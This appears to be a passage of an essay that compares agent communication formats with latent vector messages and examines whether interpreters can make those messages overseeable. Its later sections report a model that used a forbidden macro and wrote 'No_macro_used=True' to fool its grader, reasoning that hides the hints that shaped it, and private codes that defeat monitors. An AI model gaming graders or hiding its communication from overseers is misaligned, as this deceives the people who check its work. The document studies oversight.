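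FIPA (2000) listed three encodings for these messages: strings like the one above, XML, and a binary form it called bit-efficient. People working on mobile devices wanted the binary form. Helin, Laamanen and Raatikainen had pointed out in *Mobile Agent Communication in Wireless Networks* that FIPA's readable strings made poor use of a wireless link.

The bit-efficient specification, FIPA (2001), replaces the standard words with one-byte codes. Under its rules, the message above begins like this:

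```
FA                                  bit-efficient, no code table
10                                  version 1.0
08                                  inform
02 02 10 73 68 6F 70 00 01          sender: shop
03 02 10 62 75 79 65 72 00 01 01    receiver: buyer
04                                  content follows
```

The sender field takes nine bytes instead of 37. FIPA left the content uncoded, so anyone who looked at the bytes as text could still read the price, but they would need the specification to learn that 08 means "inform".

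FIPA also offered an optional table of words that had already occurred, much like HPACK's, but warned that small devices might not have enough memory for it.

### What FIPA's binary encoding saved

Helin and Laukkanen, in *Efficient Agent Communication in Wireless Environments*, encoded the same test conversations in several ways. Adding up the messages in both directions gives these totals:

| Encoding | Total bytes |
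|---|---|
| FIPA bit-efficient | 2,842 |
| Binary XML, with predefined codes | 3,162 |
| FIPA string, compressed | 3,413 |
| FIPA string | 5,648 |
| FIPA XML | 10,240 |
| Serialized Java objects | 22,556 |

The binary form was half the size of the string, but compressing the string gave most of the same saving. The largest encoding, Java's built-in serialization, was also binary. It added a description of the program's data structures to every message, which made the total four times as large as the readable version.

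The bit-efficient form was 2,806 bytes smaller than the string form, which would save 2.3 seconds at 9,600 bits per second, the slowest speed Helin and Laukkanen simulated. On their laptop, creating and parsing the messages took 197 milliseconds in string form and 90 in bit-efficient form. Most of the benefit on a slow link therefore came from sending fewer bytes. On a modern link of 1 gigabit per second, sending 2,806 fewer bytes would save 22 microseconds.

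Even on slow links, encoding was only one source of delay. With a delay of 300 milliseconds in each direction, opening a TCP connection took about 600 milliseconds, and FIPA's way of using HTTP opened a new one for each message. Helin and Laukkanen also describe an auction-like exchange in which one agent asks ten others for offers. They estimate that sending its roughly 30 messages, at 2 kilobytes each, takes more than a minute over a GSM phone link. They suggest redesigning such exchanges to send fewer messages over the wireless link.

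### Which encodings agents used

Agents on different platforms appear to have communicated mainly in text. JADE, a popular platform for FIPA agents, used strings by default, according to its administrator's guide. Users had to download an add-on for XML or the bit-efficient form, and the bit-efficient add-on had a different license.

Agentcities, a public network for testing agents, also used the string syntax. *The Agentcities Network Architecture*, by Willmott, Dale and colleagues, reports that the network grew from 14 platforms in October 2001 to 41 platforms in 21 countries about six months later, and calls it the largest agent environment anyone had deployed. The choice of one prominent network doesn't show how often agents elsewhere used each encoding.

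Within a single JADE platform, agents on different machines exchanged serialized Java objects. One owner controlled both ends, as with data-centre services. JADE's programmers presumably chose this format for convenience rather than to save space, since Java already included it and it was the largest encoding in Helin and Laukkanen's tests.

Jander and Lamersdorf later designed a more compact binary format for agents that exchange large amounts of data, such as video or simulation results. Their test message took 136,743 bytes in FIPA's text-based content language and 10,420 in their format, a ratio of 13 to 1. After gzip compression, the sizes were 5,635 and 4,241, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. The message contained about a hundred nearly identical objects, which made it unusually easy to compress. Compression also increased encoding time.

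Jander and Lamersdorf recommend choosing the format according to the stage of a project. They reason that developers need to read and edit messages while looking for errors, but that once development has ended, people no longer need to read them, and speed and size matter more. This is plausible for agents that follow fixed rules but less convincing for agents built on language models. Those agents can write something new in every message, so their owners may still want to check what they send each other.

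### What the Model Context Protocol sends

Today's best-known agent protocols also use text. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools such as a database or a search engine. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for adding MCP to programs, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads don't measure how many agents use MCP or how often.

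MCP encodes its messages with JSON-RPC, a convention for making remote calls in JSON. An agent might request the price of item 150 like this:

```
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":1,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"get_price","arguments":{"item":150}}}
```

The server copies the `id` into its reply so that the client can match the reply to its request. The example omits the `_meta` field, which now contains the protocol version and the client's capabilities in every request.

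This repetition is new in the version of July 28, 2026, which Model Context Protocol's *Versioning* lists as current. Each request now contains the information a server needs to interpret it. Previously, according to *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* (Dash, 2026), a client had to set up a session and include its number in every later request. The requests often had to return to the same server, or the servers had to share their records of the session. HPACK, by contrast, makes HTTP/2 headers smaller by relying on earlier messages. MCP's designers accepted some extra bytes in return for simpler servers, and someone reading a single request no longer has to find the start of the session.

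Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines two standard ways to deliver the messages. A client can start the tool as a program on the same computer and exchange messages with it, one per line. Email's dot rule is unnecessary here because JSON writes a line break inside a text value as `\n`. Alternatively, the client can send each message to a server over HTTP.

Over HTTP, the client also copies some fields from the JSON into the headers, so that a load balancer can route the request without parsing the body. This meets the need Kamp described for HTTP/2, but the two copies can differ, as the two lengths in HTTP/1.1 did. MCP therefore treats the body as authoritative and requires rules for rejecting requests in which the copies don't match.

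Developers may send MCP messages over other kinds of connection, but they must keep the JSON-RPC format, so a version that used protobuf instead would not follow the specification. MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool show the user an interactive page, also uses JSON-RPC for messages from the page, according to Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026).

### What Agent2Agent sends

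The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which came from Google, lets one agent give work to another. The technology blog veda.ng describes version 1.0. Each agent publishes a JSON file, the Agent Card, which lists its name, skills and address. A message to that address has one or more parts, which can contain text, a file or structured data. A text part and a data part look like this:

```
{"text":"What does item 150 cost?"}
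{"data":{"item":150},"mediaType":"application/json"}
```

A2A's main format is JSON-RPC over an encrypted web connection, but developers can also choose a REST interface or gRPC. gRPC sends messages as protobuf, so A2A has a binary option that MCP's specification doesn't provide. However, protobuf saves little space on prose. A text part with 2,000 plain characters takes 2,011 bytes as JSON and about 2,003 as protobuf. gRPC may still suit a company whose other services already use it.

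Structured data can make a message more precise. In veda.ng's example, a traveler wants a flight with an aisle seat "if cheap", and another agent has to guess what counts as cheap. A data part can instead contain `"seat":"aisle","seat_flex_usd":40`, which sets a limit a program can check. But someone has to decide on the $40, and both agents have to interpret the field name the same way.

Neither protocol settles what such names mean. *Beyond Message Passing*, by Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, compares 18 agent protocols and finds that they handle delivery and structure much better than meaning. Most rely on prompts or custom software to clarify an ambiguous request or check that the receiver has understood it. FIPA tried to solve this with shared vocabularies that agents had to agree on in advance. Language models can often work out what an unfamiliar field name means, which makes such agreements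 less necessary, but two agents can interpret the same name differently without noticing.

In a column for Communications of the ACM, Vint Cerf, who helped design TCP/IP, worried that the ambiguity of natural language might cause unexpected results, and asked whether AI systems needed a more precise way to exchange information. The Internet's core protocols are binary, but he suggested that a more text-oriented protocol, with some allowance for binary data, might be adequate between AI systems and easier for people to debug. Cerf called himself a non-expert and invited better ideas. A2A is similar in form to what he suggested, with readable messages that can also include files.

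### Bytes are cheap and tokens are slow

A language model writes a message one token at a time, and has to do a large calculation for each token. Ordinary software has no comparable cost. Take a message of 500 tokens, or about 2,000 bytes of English. The table assumes a network that carries 1 gigabit per second and a model that writes 100 tokens per second:

| Version of the message | Time to write | Time to send |
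|---|---|---|
| Original: 500 tokens, 2,000 bytes | 5 seconds | 16 microseconds |
| Half the bytes, same tokens | 5 seconds | 8 microseconds |
| 40 percent fewer tokens, 1,200 bytes | 3 seconds | 9.6 microseconds |

Halving the bytes saves 8 microseconds, while cutting 40 percent of the tokens saves 2 seconds, which is 250,000 times as much. The sending times leave out network delay, which is the same for all three versions.

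The result doesn't depend much on the model's speed. At 1,000 tokens per second, the shorter message would still save 0.2 seconds. The savings in writing time and sending time would be equal only if the model wrote 25 million tokens per second, or if the network slowed to 4,000 bits per second, less than half the slowest speed that Helin and Laukkanen simulated for mobile phones.

The cost in money follows the same pattern, because AI companies commonly charge by the token. Suppose a model costs $10 per million output tokens and network traffic costs 10 cents per gigabyte. A company whose agents send a million of these messages a day would save $2,000 a day by cutting 40 percent of the tokens, but only 10 cents a day by halving the bytes. Cutting tokens would still save far more if these illustrative prices were somewhat different.

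A binary encoding does not reduce the number of tokens, because the model writes text and a program converts it afterwards. Having the model write the binary message itself would probably be worse, because it would have to use a printable form such as base64, which tends to take many tokens, and a single wrong character could corrupt the message.

The JSON around a message usually adds no tokens either. In the MCP request above, the model typically supplies only the tool's name and the arguments, about a fifth of the 101 bytes, and the client program adds the rest. A company could replace that envelope with protobuf and save some bytes and processing, as it might for any other service, but its agents would not answer noticeably faster. Developers would have to use latent messages for agents to avoid writing tokens altogether.

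The receiving model also has to read the message. Models read much faster than they write because they can process many input tokens at once, but a long message uses up more of the model's limited context. If the conversation continues, the model may have to take those tokens into account at every later step, and the company may pay for them again.

Agents that talk aloud also have to synthesize speech and recognize it, which can introduce mistakes. In a demonstration called Gibberlink, from a 2025 hackathon in London, two voice agents discovered that they were both AI systems and switched from spoken English to beeps. *The Internet Is for Agents*, by the technology consultant Keith MacKay, explains that the developers had programmed the switch, although viewers suspected a secret language. The beeps came from GGWave, an existing open-source program that encodes data as sound, and a screen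 displayed the text for people. Anyone with GGWave could decode the beeps, so this was a binary protocol with an ordinary decoder. The switch removed the need for speech synthesis and recognition, but beeps alone wouldn't reduce the number of tokens that a language model has to write.

### One table in JSON and TOON

Developers who want to save tokens can keep using text but remove the repetition. Token-Oriented Object Notation, or TOON, is a format designed for this. Here is a small price list in JSON:

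```
{"items":[{"id":1,"name":"Lamp","price":40},
{"id":2,"name":"Desk","price":150},
{"id":3,"name":"Chair","price":75}]}
```

In TOON, it becomes:

```
items[3]{id,name,price}:
  1,Lamp,40
  2,Desk,150
  3,Chair,75
```

The first line of a TOON table gives the list's name, the number of rows and the field names. Each row then contains only values. TOON uses indentation instead of braces for data that doesn't fit into a table.

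How much TOON saves depends on what it replaces. These are the sizes of the same price list in five layouts, with no line breaks in the compact JSON versions:

| Layout | Bytes |
|---|---|
| JSON with indentation | 225 |
| Compact JSON | 115 |
| Compact JSON, with field names listed once | 86 |
| TOON | 62 |
| Comma-separated values (CSV) | 45 |

TOON is 72 percent smaller than the indented JSON but only 46 percent smaller than the compact JSON. More than half of the 46 percent saving comes from listing the field names once, which a developer can also do in JSON. CSV, an old spreadsheet format, is even smaller, but it leaves out the list's name and the number of rows.

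The saving also depends on the data. TOON would be about 65 percent smaller than compact JSON with many more rows, but only about 21 percent smaller for a single item outside a list. It saves almost nothing on a long paragraph of English, because it has to keep the words.

These figures count bytes, and the number of tokens doesn't shrink in exact proportion. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may treat a long run of spaces as one token but split an unusual word into several. MacKay says TOON uses 30 to 60 percent fewer tokens and that models answer more accurately with it on structured tasks, but he doesn't describe the tests behind these claims. A company can check the token saving by running its own messages through its model's tokenizer. To check the accuracy claim, it would have to give a model the same data in both formats, ask the same questions and compare the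 answers.

Mistakes can cancel out the saving from a compact format. Suppose the format reduces a message from 500 tokens to 300, and the receiver asks for the message again whenever it can't understand it. If the longer format never fails, the compact one uses fewer tokens as long as it fails less than 40 percent of the time. But this assumes that the receiver notices every failure. If it reads 150 as the price of the wrong item and places an order, the error could cost far more than the tokens.

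The saving also depends on whether a program or a model writes the table. If a program takes the price list from a database and converts it to TOON, the receiving model has fewer tokens to read, but no model saves any writing time. If a model writes the table, it saves writing time too, but it has to get the format right, including stating the number of rows before it has written them. Rose described the same drawback of length prefixes. The row count does let the receiver tell if a row is missing.

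A person can read the three-row table easily, but MacKay thinks TOON becomes harder to follow in larger structures because the field names appear only in the header. In a table with 20 columns and 500 rows, someone looking at the last row would have to count commas to find the price. Searching a TOON log for "Desk" with grep would return `2,Desk,150` without the field names, whereas the same search in a log with one JSON record per line would return the names too. A program can convert TOON back to JSON unambiguously, so a company could let its agents use TOON and show its staff the JSON.

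### Shorter sentences for agents

TOON shortens data, but agents also exchange instructions. Hwang (2026), in *Semantic Interlingua Layer Protocol (SILP)*, proposes a compact text format for these, which could travel inside MCP or A2A messages. It is an individual's draft, not an IETF standard. In one of its examples, an agent should start a hike if it doesn't rain tomorrow, and otherwise start a card game indoors:

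`if !rain(t+1): start(hike) else start(cards@indoor)`

Here `!` means "not" and `t+1` means tomorrow. A program can convert this line to a JSON record of the action, its conditions and the alternative, and back. Hwang requires the conversion to preserve the meaning, but not every byte. SILP also allows ordinary English, but a program can't reliably convert that back to the record.

Hwang chose the draft's vocabulary by counting tokens instead of letters. He approved 13 action words, including "cancel", "book" and "translate", because each takes exactly one token in the tokenizers of six model families, and excluded "escalate" because it takes two or three depending on the model. So a format can be compact for one company's model and less compact for another's. Binary protocols don't have this problem because a byte is the same size everywhere.

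SILP's messages are short and fairly readable, but a reader can still misunderstand them. The draft lets a sender include the word "parallel" in a list of actions, which most people would take to mean that the agent should perform them at the same time. But Hwang hasn't yet defined what the word does, and the rules still require the agent to perform them in order.

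## Are latent messages between AI models comparable to binary protocols?

People can't read protobuf messages or latent messages directly. A program with the right schema can recover everything in a protobuf message, but no program can do the same for a latent message, because nobody has defined what its numbers mean. The best available tools describe a model's internal states in English, and they usually get the subject right but often get the details wrong.

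### What one model passes to another

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and revises it in dozens of successive layers. It uses the last layer's output to choose the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A second model that receives the text has to turn the tokens back into vectors. With a latent message, the sender skips the slow step of choosing tokens one at a time and transmits some of its vectors, which the receiver uses directly.

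*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen works on latent communication. In some, models send embeddings, the vectors that enter a model's first layer. In others, they send hidden states, which come out of later layers, or the KV cache, the data that a model stores about every earlier token at every layer to avoid recalculating it.

Liu estimates that one token conveys at most about 17 bits, while one hidden state has room for more than 40,000. A hidden state can reflect alternatives to the chosen word and their probabilities, which the word itself leaves out. But this comparison overstates the advantage of latent messages, because a sentence has many tokens and much of a vector may be useless to the receiver. Liu warns that a larger message can make the receiver's answers worse if the two models' internal representations aren't aligned.

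Latent messages also take far more bytes than text. The table assumes two bytes per number, a network that carries 1 gigabit per second, and a model whose cache holds 2,048 numbers per token in each of 36 layers:

| What the sender transmits | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens of text | 2 kilobytes | 16 microseconds |
| 64 vectors of 4,096 numbers | 524 kilobytes | 4.2 milliseconds |
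| KV cache for 500 tokens | 74 megabytes | 0.6 seconds |
| KV cache for 10,000 tokens | 1.5 gigabytes | 12 seconds |

A binary protocol usually saves bytes, whereas a latent message spends bytes to avoid writing tokens, which is the slow and expensive part of agents' communication. Liu gives a condition for when this is worthwhile:

`time saved > setup + size / bandwidth + alignment + injection`

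Alignment means converting the vectors so that a different model can use them, and injection means inserting them into the receiver's calculations. If a model needs five seconds to write 500 tokens, the 4.2 milliseconds needed to send 64 vectors hardly matter. Sending the cache for 10,000 tokens over the same network could easily take longer than having the receiver process the text itself.

### HyLaT and LatCom

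*HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines latent messages with text. Each agent sends six vectors that stand for its reasoning, followed by a short written answer such as "My answer is B".

The model trained in two stages. In the first, it learned from questions that came with a detailed explanation and a short answer. It had to produce six vectors and then the right answer, and the training pushed its internal state just before the answer towards the state it would have had after writing the explanation. In the second stage, two agents trained on each other's messages. Without the second stage, average accuracy fell from 57.8 to 43.6 percent, and 22 percent of the outputs had the wrong format.

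In the main test, three agents built on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, discussed each question for two rounds. The questions came from eight collections, with 300 from each. These are the averages:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, untrained | 46.2% | 114 | 1.25 |
| Three agents, untrained, text | 49.5% | 1,248 | 13.15 |
| Three agents, trained, text | 58.4% | 505 | 5.47 |
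| Three agents, trained, vectors only until the last round | 56.2% | 57 | 0.70 |
| HyLaT | 57.8% | 72 | 1.47 |

Mou and colleagues report that HyLaT used 13.3 times fewer tokens than the text method that used the fewest, but the agents using that method had no extra training. The fairer comparison is with agents that had the same training and wrote everything out. HyLaT used a seventh of their tokens, took just over a quarter of their time, and was 0.6 points less accurate. That is still a large reduction, but Mou and colleagues tested only small models, with at most 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). HyLaT also doesn't yet work with vLLM, software that companies commonly use to run models for many users.

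A person can read each HyLaT agent's answer after every round, but not its reasons. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the latent part "remains opaque". They found that vectors from the same collection of questions clustered together, so the vectors evidently reflect the subject, but this clustering reveals little about what one agent told another. If an agent writes B while its vectors push the receiver towards C, a person reading the log won't see the mismatch. Liu wants such systems to tie the text and the latent part together, and cites experiments in which checks of the text alone missed tampering with the latent part.

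*LatCom* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the growth in data when several agents report to one. In the tests, a mathematics agent, a science agent and a programming agent each produce 40 vectors. A trained compressor reduces these to 64 vectors, called slots, which the receiving model uses to write the final answer. The number of slots stays the same if more agents join.

LatCom averaged 76.3 percent on seven tests with the model Qwen3-4B, compared with 75.9 percent for LatentMAS, an earlier system that passes on whole KV caches, and 75.6 percent for agents using text. LatCom was 2.46 times as fast as LatentMAS and produced 70.3 percent fewer output tokens. With only 8 slots, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 89.8 to 80.2 percent, but 128 slots did no better than 64.

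CLP can restore a compressed log exactly, but LatCom has no way to restore the senders' vectors. Zhang and colleagues trained the compressor to help the receiver answer questions, not to preserve everything the senders produced. They suspect that compression loses fine detail, since passing on everything still worked better for some programming tasks. They describe the slots as "receiver-readable", meaning that the receiving model can read them.

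A latent message may raise a receiver's accuracy even if the receiver doesn't use the message's content. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) replaced each latent message with one about an unrelated question. Across five combinations of method and test, accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points, even where communication had raised it by 15.4. The extra vectors may have worked as a general prompt that helped the receiver answer any question. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues trained LatCom to do better with matching messages than with mismatched ones.

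Wu and colleagues also built a system in which the messages did affect the results. A small model scored 37.5 percent on its own, 78.0 percent with messages from a larger one, and 36.4 percent with messages about the wrong questions. Swapping messages in this way can show that a message had an effect, but not what it meant.

### Putting a model's states into words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) is the most developed attempt to read these numbers. The researchers train two additional copies of the model whose activations, or internal vectors, they want to explain. The first copy receives an activation and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The second receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. The pair, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA),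 gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.

The NLAs for three Claude models captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. But their explanations often made false claims about the text the model was reading, and more training didn't make these less common. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens and check important findings by other methods.

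*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives an example of the problem. A notice about a Korean language event mentioned Cornell gift cards. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen3-8B correctly described a university event about Korean, but connected it with Berkeley and Loyola Chicago.

They reduced such errors by rewarding the NLA for true claims and penalizing it for false ones during a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. One described the Korean notice as an "Academic event or presentation announcement", which is accurate but not much use to an investigator.

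Explanations can also reveal things the model can't report on its own. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English. It guessed better from explanations of its own activations than from the essays. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test, in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one.

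In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much the details of an explanation contribute to a good reconstruction by changing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in explanations from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The quality of the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2 percent of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test misses many real effects. Even so, an explanation can lead to a good reconstruction while most of its details are wrong.

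This kind of reading also takes many tokens. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining the six vectors in one HyLaT message would take about 3,000. That is roughly 36 times the 84 or so tokens per message that the trained agents wrote when they used text. NanoLog, by comparison, turns a stored record back into text in about a microsecond. A company could save money by explaining only a sample of its agents' messages, but it would then miss whatever the others contained.

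These studies tested activations that arise while a model processes text. HyLaT and LatCom train vectors for another model to use, and an NLA might describe those vectors less accurately. Training an NLA on them might help, but the accuracy figures above don't show how well that would work.

### A vector and a protobuf message

A person needs a schema and a decoder to understand the protobuf bytes `08 96 01`, just as they need a trained interpreter, such as an NLA, to understand a latent vector.

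| | Protobuf with its schema | Vector with a trained interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Result of decoding | The exact content | A description that may be wrong |
| Source of the meanings | A file written by developers | Training |
| After an update | Old decoders can read the fields they know | The interpreter may need retraining |
| How an outsider can check | Use an independent decoder | No reliable method yet |

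A computer can copy a vector's numbers perfectly, but the difficulty is working out what they mean. The bytes `08 96 01` are also ambiguous without a schema, but they have only a few possible meanings, and the schema specifies which one is right. There is no comparable list of possible meanings for a vector, and no file that could specify the right one.

Developers choose the meaning of a protobuf field and write it down, whereas the HyLaT agents learned the meaning of their vectors through practice, which is why they did so badly without it. Liu points out that two models can use vectors of the same size in incompatible ways. In Liu's classification, twelve of the eighteen works assume that both agents use the same model, and only two connect models with different designs. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that copies of one model can share caches directly, while different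 models generally need a learned conversion. HyLaT can connect a Llama model and a Qwen model, but each model needs a small trained translator.

Updates are a problem even when the company stays with one model. In Dingeto's experiments, simple programs that read information from a model's activations became almost useless after the model was trained for 1,500 more steps. The information was still there, and a correction calculated from matching pairs of old and new activations restored the programs in all nine cases. But someone has to notice the failure first, and the correction requires both versions of the model.

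Small updates to a model may do less damage to its NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good results when they used an NLA on related versions of the same model, though they didn't study this carefully. Reusing an NLA would help auditors, because *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) estimates that training a new one for every modified copy of a model would cost more than the audit itself. A company that keeps logs of latent messages would probably also have to keep the matching model and interpreter, much as NanoLog's users must keep the right dictionary.

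Checking a decoding is harder still. Two programmers who independently write protobuf decoders from the published rules will both get 150. An NLA's explanation can be tested by reconstruction, but the two models involved learn together and can develop private meanings. If the first model always writes "refund" for payments and "payment" for refunds, the second can learn to swap them back. The reconstruction would be as good as before, but anyone reading the explanation would mistake a payment for a refund, or a refund for a payment.

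*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a reconstruction score stays the same under any consistent swap of this kind, so no score can guarantee that a reader will understand the explanation correctly.

It isn't clear how often private codes arise in practice. Dingeto found them in all five standard training runs on small artificial examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in Claude's NLAs, because paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction. Denamganaï found them in one of two released NLAs.

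Private codes weren't the main problem in Denamganaï's own tests, however. The tests used about 190 real conversations with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a true account and several false ones that differed in one or two details, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark". Another language model then tried to pick out the true account. Its scores ranged from 0 percent, meaning the evidence was no help, to 100 percent, meaning a perfect ranking. It scored 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma when it read the NLA's explanations, compared with 92 to 100 percent when it read the conversations themselves.

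The explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. An inspector using an NLA might therefore learn that two agents are discussing a refund, but couldn't reliably learn whether they agreed on $40 or $400. With protobuf, the amount is as easy to recover as the topic.

The conversation had an advantage in this test because it contained every fact in question. NLAs might be more useful for finding out what a model is doing internally. Denamganaï tested this by checking whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A simple statistical test could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint.

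Developers could make parts of a vector more like a protobuf field. Dingeto trained a small model, Pythia-160M, so that a simple program could detect from its activations whether certain chosen words had appeared in the text. Given a true claim and a false claim about those words, the program rated the true one higher 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without this training. An outsider could use this method to check a vector, but only for content the developers selected in advance.

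### What readable text can hide

Text can be hard to understand too. Before developers put JavaScript code on a website, they usually run it through a minifier, which removes spaces and shortens names so that the page loads faster. Take a function that calculates a price:

```
function totalPrice(price, quantity) {
  return price * quantity;
}
```

After minification, it might look like this:

`function t(n,r){return n*r}`

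Both versions are text, but it is no longer clear what the second is for. A formatting tool can restore the line breaks but not the words `price` and `quantity`. Developers can recover those from a source map, a separate file that links the short version to the original. Protobuf also requires a separate file to recover the names. Even without the source map, a patient reader can see that the function multiplies two numbers, since the code has to contain everything the browser will do.

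A model's written reasoning has no such guarantee. Researchers test it by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that an expert prefers answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, mentioned some types of hint as little as 25 percent of the time.

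The percentage depends on how researchers decide what counts as a mention and on the type of model. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, the choice of method alone can change the result by up to 30 points. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than other models, though it tested only hints that appealed to a user's opinion.

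Text can also be false, and a person who can read it without a decoder could still be misled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training task in which Claude Mythos Preview had to avoid macros, which are reusable pieces of code. The model used one anyway and put `No_macro_used=True` at the top of its script. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model was trying to fool whoever graded the task.

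This weakens the case for text, but text is still easier to inspect than latent messages. Being able to read a message doesn't make its sender trustworthy, and a protobuf message can contain a false price too. In the macro example, an inspector could compare the false line with the rest of the script. When agents exchange only text, a complete log contains everything they told each other, even if it leaves out their reasons. A log of latent messages can be just as complete, but an inspector can't tell from it what the agents said or why.

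### Three predictions for AI agents

The experience of data centres suggests that companies will choose the more efficient format. Google and LinkedIn used protobuf because they controlled both ends of the connection, and a company that runs a team of agents is in the same position. The potential savings are also larger. Protobuf shortened the total time for Atlassian's slowest requests by about 20 percent, while HyLaT's agents finished 73 percent sooner than equally trained agents using text. Few people read every message between programs, and agents can still write their final answers in text. On this view, today's interpreters are immature, and better ones will follow, as they did for HTTP/2.

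Mou et al. and Zhang et al. argue that latent messages are more efficient than text, but neither group predicts that they will replace it. Liu supports latent messages when the agents work closely together, the user doesn't need to see the messages, the models can share vectors, and speed is critical. Many companies can't meet these conditions yet because they rent models from providers that don't give them access to the models' internal states.

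Text has better prospects between independent parties. Liu prefers text when agents belong to different organizations or people need to supervise them, and says companies should treat a purely latent channel from outside as "an untrusted binary interface". A cryptographic signature can prove who sent a vector and that nobody altered it, but not that the contents are harmless. With text, the receiving company can at least search the message for instructions it doesn't want its agent to follow.

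Public latent messages would also need many translators. To connect ten kinds of model directly, developers would have to train 90 translators, one for each direction between each pair, and maintain them as the models changed. JSON avoids this problem because programs in every programming language can read it, and ordinary language avoids it because language models can all read it. A shared format for vectors could reduce the number to 20, with one translator into the format and one out of it for each model. Liu considers such a format a promising direction for research. Companies might also avoid the problem by all using the same open model, but they would have to agree on when to update it.

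There is also a case for rejecting the historical comparison altogether. When engineers adopted HTTP/2, protobuf and NanoLog, they kept programs that could recover the content exactly. If a key or schema was missing, they knew what was missing and could look for it. When an NLA invents a detail, nothing marks it as invented. People stopped reading bytes directly when a decoder could do it for them, so the history of software isn't evidence that they will accept messages that nobody can decode, or that they could supervise a system that used them. Neither Denamganaï nor Dingeto discusses network protocols, but their results are the strongest support for this argument.

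The argument goes slightly too far, because companies already use some data that people can't decode exactly. Search engines and recommendation systems have passed learned vectors between programs for years, and engineers judge the vectors by the quality of the results. But those vectors mostly help rank pages or products, while agents could use latent messages to agree on a purchase or a change to a company's software.

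Oversight may not always require exact decoding. An inspector who learns only that two agents are discussing how to avoid a check has good reason to stop them. In Anthropic's auditing test, an imperfect interpreter helped, but the auditor who had one still failed at least 85 percent of the time.
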